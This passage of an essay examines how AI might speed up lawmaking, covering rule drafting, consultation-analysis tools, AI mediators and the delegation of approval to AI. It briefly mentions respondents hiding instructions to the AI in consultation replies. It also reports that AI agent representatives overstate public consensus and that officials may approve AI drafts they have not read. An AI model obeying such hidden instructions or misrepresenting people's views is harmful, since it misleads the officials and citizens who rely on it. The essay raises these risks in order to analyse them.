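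The formula covers one law at a time, so it can understate the benefit where rules wait for staff. If drafting and analysis also use 40 per cent of an agency's staff time and become ten times quicker, each rule needs 64 per cent as much work, and the same staff could finish about 56 per cent more rules a year. At OSHA, where rules have waited years for officials' attention, the shorter queue could matter more than the faster drafting.

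### Finding problems and drafting rules

The clearest example so far of AI helping to find a problem is Mythos, which showed the danger of AI hacking by finding software flaws itself. Few harms can be demonstrated so directly. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), many policymakers and analysts now also ask commercial language models to interpret AI bills and even score them. The answers vary with the model and the wording of the question, and the value judgements behind them are rarely visible.

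ProPublica reported in early 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft rules. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, and that a rule should go from idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

Those are targets, and the known results are much more limited. At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the federal code. The department had also used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

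Zerzan said the department wanted rules that were "good enough". A court may require more, because American agencies must show that they reasoned their way to a rule, and OSHA lost its fastest standard because it had not shown this. Suppose AI saves six months of drafting but raises the chance that a court strikes the rule down from 10 to 40 per cent, and starting again takes 24 months. The extra risk would add 7.2 months on average, more than the six saved. Careful checking would reduce the risk, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers.

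The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan to bring AI into every stage of lawmaking. Its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office for this purpose in April 2025, as Al Khawaldeh reported in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* (2025). Officials expect lawmaking to become up to 70 per cent faster and 50 per cent cheaper, though The Express Tribune attributes both figures to internal projections. By Amdahl's law, AI can cut the total time by 70 per cent only if it speeds up steps that now take up at least 70 per cent of it.

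The UAE has not yet reported results from AI-assisted lawmaking. The government set out its vision in a white paper in January 2026, and the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, warned businesses to expect more frequent rule changes if that vision is realised. The government is still developing the system, according to *Maryam Al Hammadi*, the UAE Cabinet's account of remarks by its secretary-general.

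According to the same account, the UAE has already updated 90 per cent of its federal legislation to prepare for the new system. The country's national council can advise on laws but not block them, so approval was probably quick to begin with. Even if the plan succeeds, the gain in speed would probably be smaller in a country whose parliament has a strong opposition.

### Sorting what the public says

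The British government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year. Officials or contractors usually read a sample of the replies, agree on a list of themes, and then go through the rest marking which themes each one mentions. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, proposes the themes, lets officials edit the list, and then labels every reply.

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. The government says the tool helped speed up its decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat, but doesn't say by how much.

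Evaluators measure accuracy with the F1 score, which compares the tool's labels for a reply with a person's:

F1 = 2 × labels in common ÷ (tool's labels + person's labels).

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) compares the themes that the AI tool Consult and human reviewers picked for replies to a consultation on disability benefits. For the evaluation, 125 people checked 87,738 replies. If Consult picks themes A and B and a reviewer picks A, B and C, four of their five picks match, so the score is 0.8. Consult scored 0.82 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.71 against each other.

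That comparison is biased in Consult's favor because reviewers started from its labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. Two people who edit the same labels independently will usually differ more from each other than either does from the original.

The British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested the department's own tool more strictly. The tool scored 0.93 against labels that researchers had made by correcting its output, but 0.75 against labels that people had made without seeing its output. Working alone, it found about three-quarters of the themes that people had found. Its labels still matched people's labels about as well as those matched one another, so the remaining errors may be no worse than those of analysis by people.

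The department estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70 per cent of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. People still have to design the questions, check the themes and write the report. If responding takes four months of a 24-month process, a 60 per cent saving would shorten it by about 2.4 months, or a tenth.

Consult's headline figure, a saving of 75,000 days of officials' work a year, is a target. In its first live use, in spring 2025, officials in Scotland still read all of the roughly 2,000 replies themselves, according to DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025). The technology secretary promised then that other departments would use it "very soon". In September 2026 the Incubator for AI was testing Consult on a small number of consultations, could not accept new ones, and planned a wider roll-out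 in 2027, according to its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The tool does its work in two hours, but on that plan it will reach general use about two years after its first live use.

Counting themes can also miss the most useful replies to a consultation. One engineer who spots a dangerous flaw may matter more than ten thousand people repeating a familiar point. Models trained to do well on average tend to do worse on rare cases, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The transport department's tool lists rare themes separately for this reason. The department is also testing whether people could skew the analysis by hiding instructions to the AI in their replies.

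### The Habermas Machine

Most of the longest delays come from disagreement, so a good AI mediator could save more time than any drafting tool. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

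Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the machine chose among them by simulating an election. Members ranked the drafts they received and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the machine then revised. One question took about 15 minutes.

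In 75 of the groups, a randomly chosen member also acted as a mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the others liked best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the majority side of a question minus the percentage on the minority side. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals roughly one such change of mind in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. The benefit may come from having any mediator at all, because groups also converged in the rounds where the human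 mediator's statement won.

Minority opinions had a weight of about 36 per cent in the machine's revised statements, although minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Opinion moved in a common direction on five of the nine topics. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. Laws often stall over questions like Brexit, where people have already taken sides.

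No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, acknowledges that researchers have tested such tools relatively little. It defines "common ground" as claims people accept for the sake of the conversation, which need not be their deepest beliefs. Accepting a claim in this way is much easier than voting for a law. Some critics also object to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation.

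Other experiments provide modest support for using AI mediators. Hale and Gratch (2026) found in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* that AI reduced negative emotion better than novice human mediators did, but they found only marginal evidence that it helped people find better deals. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), AI prepared people for mediation about as well as human mediators did.

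In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people bargained over the sale of a web address. Once they had a deal, an AI interviewed each of them in confidence and proposed a better one, which replaced the first only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 per cent of the time. The AI usually kept the price the same and added other terms. A buyer who hides an urgent deadline while negotiating the price can safely reveal it once the price is settled, and may find that the seller wants a quick sale too.

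Legislators could use a confidential go-between of this kind, but the experiment had two conditions that are rare in politics. The buyers and sellers knew they weren't competing for their bonuses, whereas a party may gain votes when its rival's bill fails. They had also already struck a deal before the AI was brought in, and Congress has not yet reached a first deal on frontier AI.

Even a very good AI mediator saves little time by working quickly. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes. But as Low, Duys and colleagues point out in *Habermolt* (2026), everyone still has to read, write and come back for the next round, so human attention limits the process. A mediator would shorten lawmaking mainly by ending deadlocks that might otherwise last for years, but nobody has yet shown that AI can do this in a legislature.

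### AI advisers and human schedules

In a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help leaders a great deal, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to hold back good decisions. They also think that institutions' usual way of learning, by trial and error over human lifetimes, would be far too slow. They therefore want governments to start building AI tools for collective decisions now, and to remove the rules that make such tools hard for officials to use.

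An optimist can reply that AI advisers would ease much of the limit that human thinking speed sets on lawmaking, even if nobody thought any faster. An adviser could reduce a minister's forty files to the four decisions that matter, check a draft for loopholes overnight, and suggest a compromise before the meeting starts.

In the earlier estimate for the US House of Representatives, a very long bill took 106 hours, 70 of them for reading and understanding it. If advisers cut those 70 hours to seven, the total would fall to 43 hours, or from nearly three working weeks to about one. That is a large saving, but the time spent on this work was never the main cause of delay.

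The reply is stronger when many questions arrive at once. If ten times as many bills need attention each year, saving 63 hours on each could determine whether members understand what they are voting on. But they have to trust the advice. If the parties use different models and get different assessments of the same bill, they may spend the saved time arguing about which one is right.

### Carrying out a rule

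Once a rule exists, software can apply it almost immediately if the rule concerns something that software controls. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, by Weyl, Evans and White, reports that in mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that within hours the company disabled both models for every customer. The order took effect quickly because one company controlled the product, but the shutdown also affected people the order didn't cover.

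India has a longer record of automated administration, mostly without advanced AI. Its biometric identity system, Aadhaar, covers more than 1.3 billion people and helps the government pay benefits directly to recipients. Some of the poorest people lost food rations and pensions when the system failed to recognise them. A software fault can repeat the same mistake across a country before anyone notices, whereas an official who wrongly refuses claims harms one person at a time. Faster enforcement therefore needs a quick appeals process with enough people to run it.

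### Taking people out of approval

Having AI also take over bargaining and approval would save more time than any other change. It could cut the 14 months left in the earlier example to days.

Letting an AI model make laws would also remove the main reason people accept laws they dislike. Citizens who lose a vote had a say in it, can find out who was responsible, and can help vote them out at the next election. They couldn't vote out an AI model. Its developer or the official who switched it on could answer for its decisions, but neither would have made them in the usual sense.

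Keeping people formally in charge may not solve this. Weyl and colleagues cite an argument by several economists that once text costs almost nothing to produce, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check it. If Gemini can draft a rule in 20 minutes and a lawyer needs 40 hours to check it, the department can produce 120 drafts in the time a lawyer takes to check one. Officials would then have to approve rules they haven't read or let the drafts pile up. Legislators could end up in the same position. A legislator who approves 500 pages of AI drafting after reading a one-page AI summary has left most of the choices to the AI.

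AI representatives might make it faster to get people's consent to a law, but they may not represent those people's views accurately. On Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, an AI agent interviews a person and then joins debates on that person's behalf, and the person can correct it later. The agents' opinions were probably more alike than their users' views. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote unaided had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.65 when the agent first interviewed its user on the topic. The 0.65 figure comes from only 33 opinions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

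*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents reached full agreement far more often than the human groups they were imitating. About 20 per cent of the people stayed silent, compared with 0.2 per cent of the agents. A government that consulted such agents instead of citizens could get a quick answer but wrongly conclude that the public had consented.

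Narrower delegation would preserve more consent. Regulators could let AI adjust the price movement that triggers a trading halt, within limits people set and with a person able to reverse any change. A bad adjustment would probably show up within days and be easy to undo. The same arrangement would be much harder to defend for a rule that sends people to prison or shuts down a business, because reversing the rule later would not restore what they had lost.
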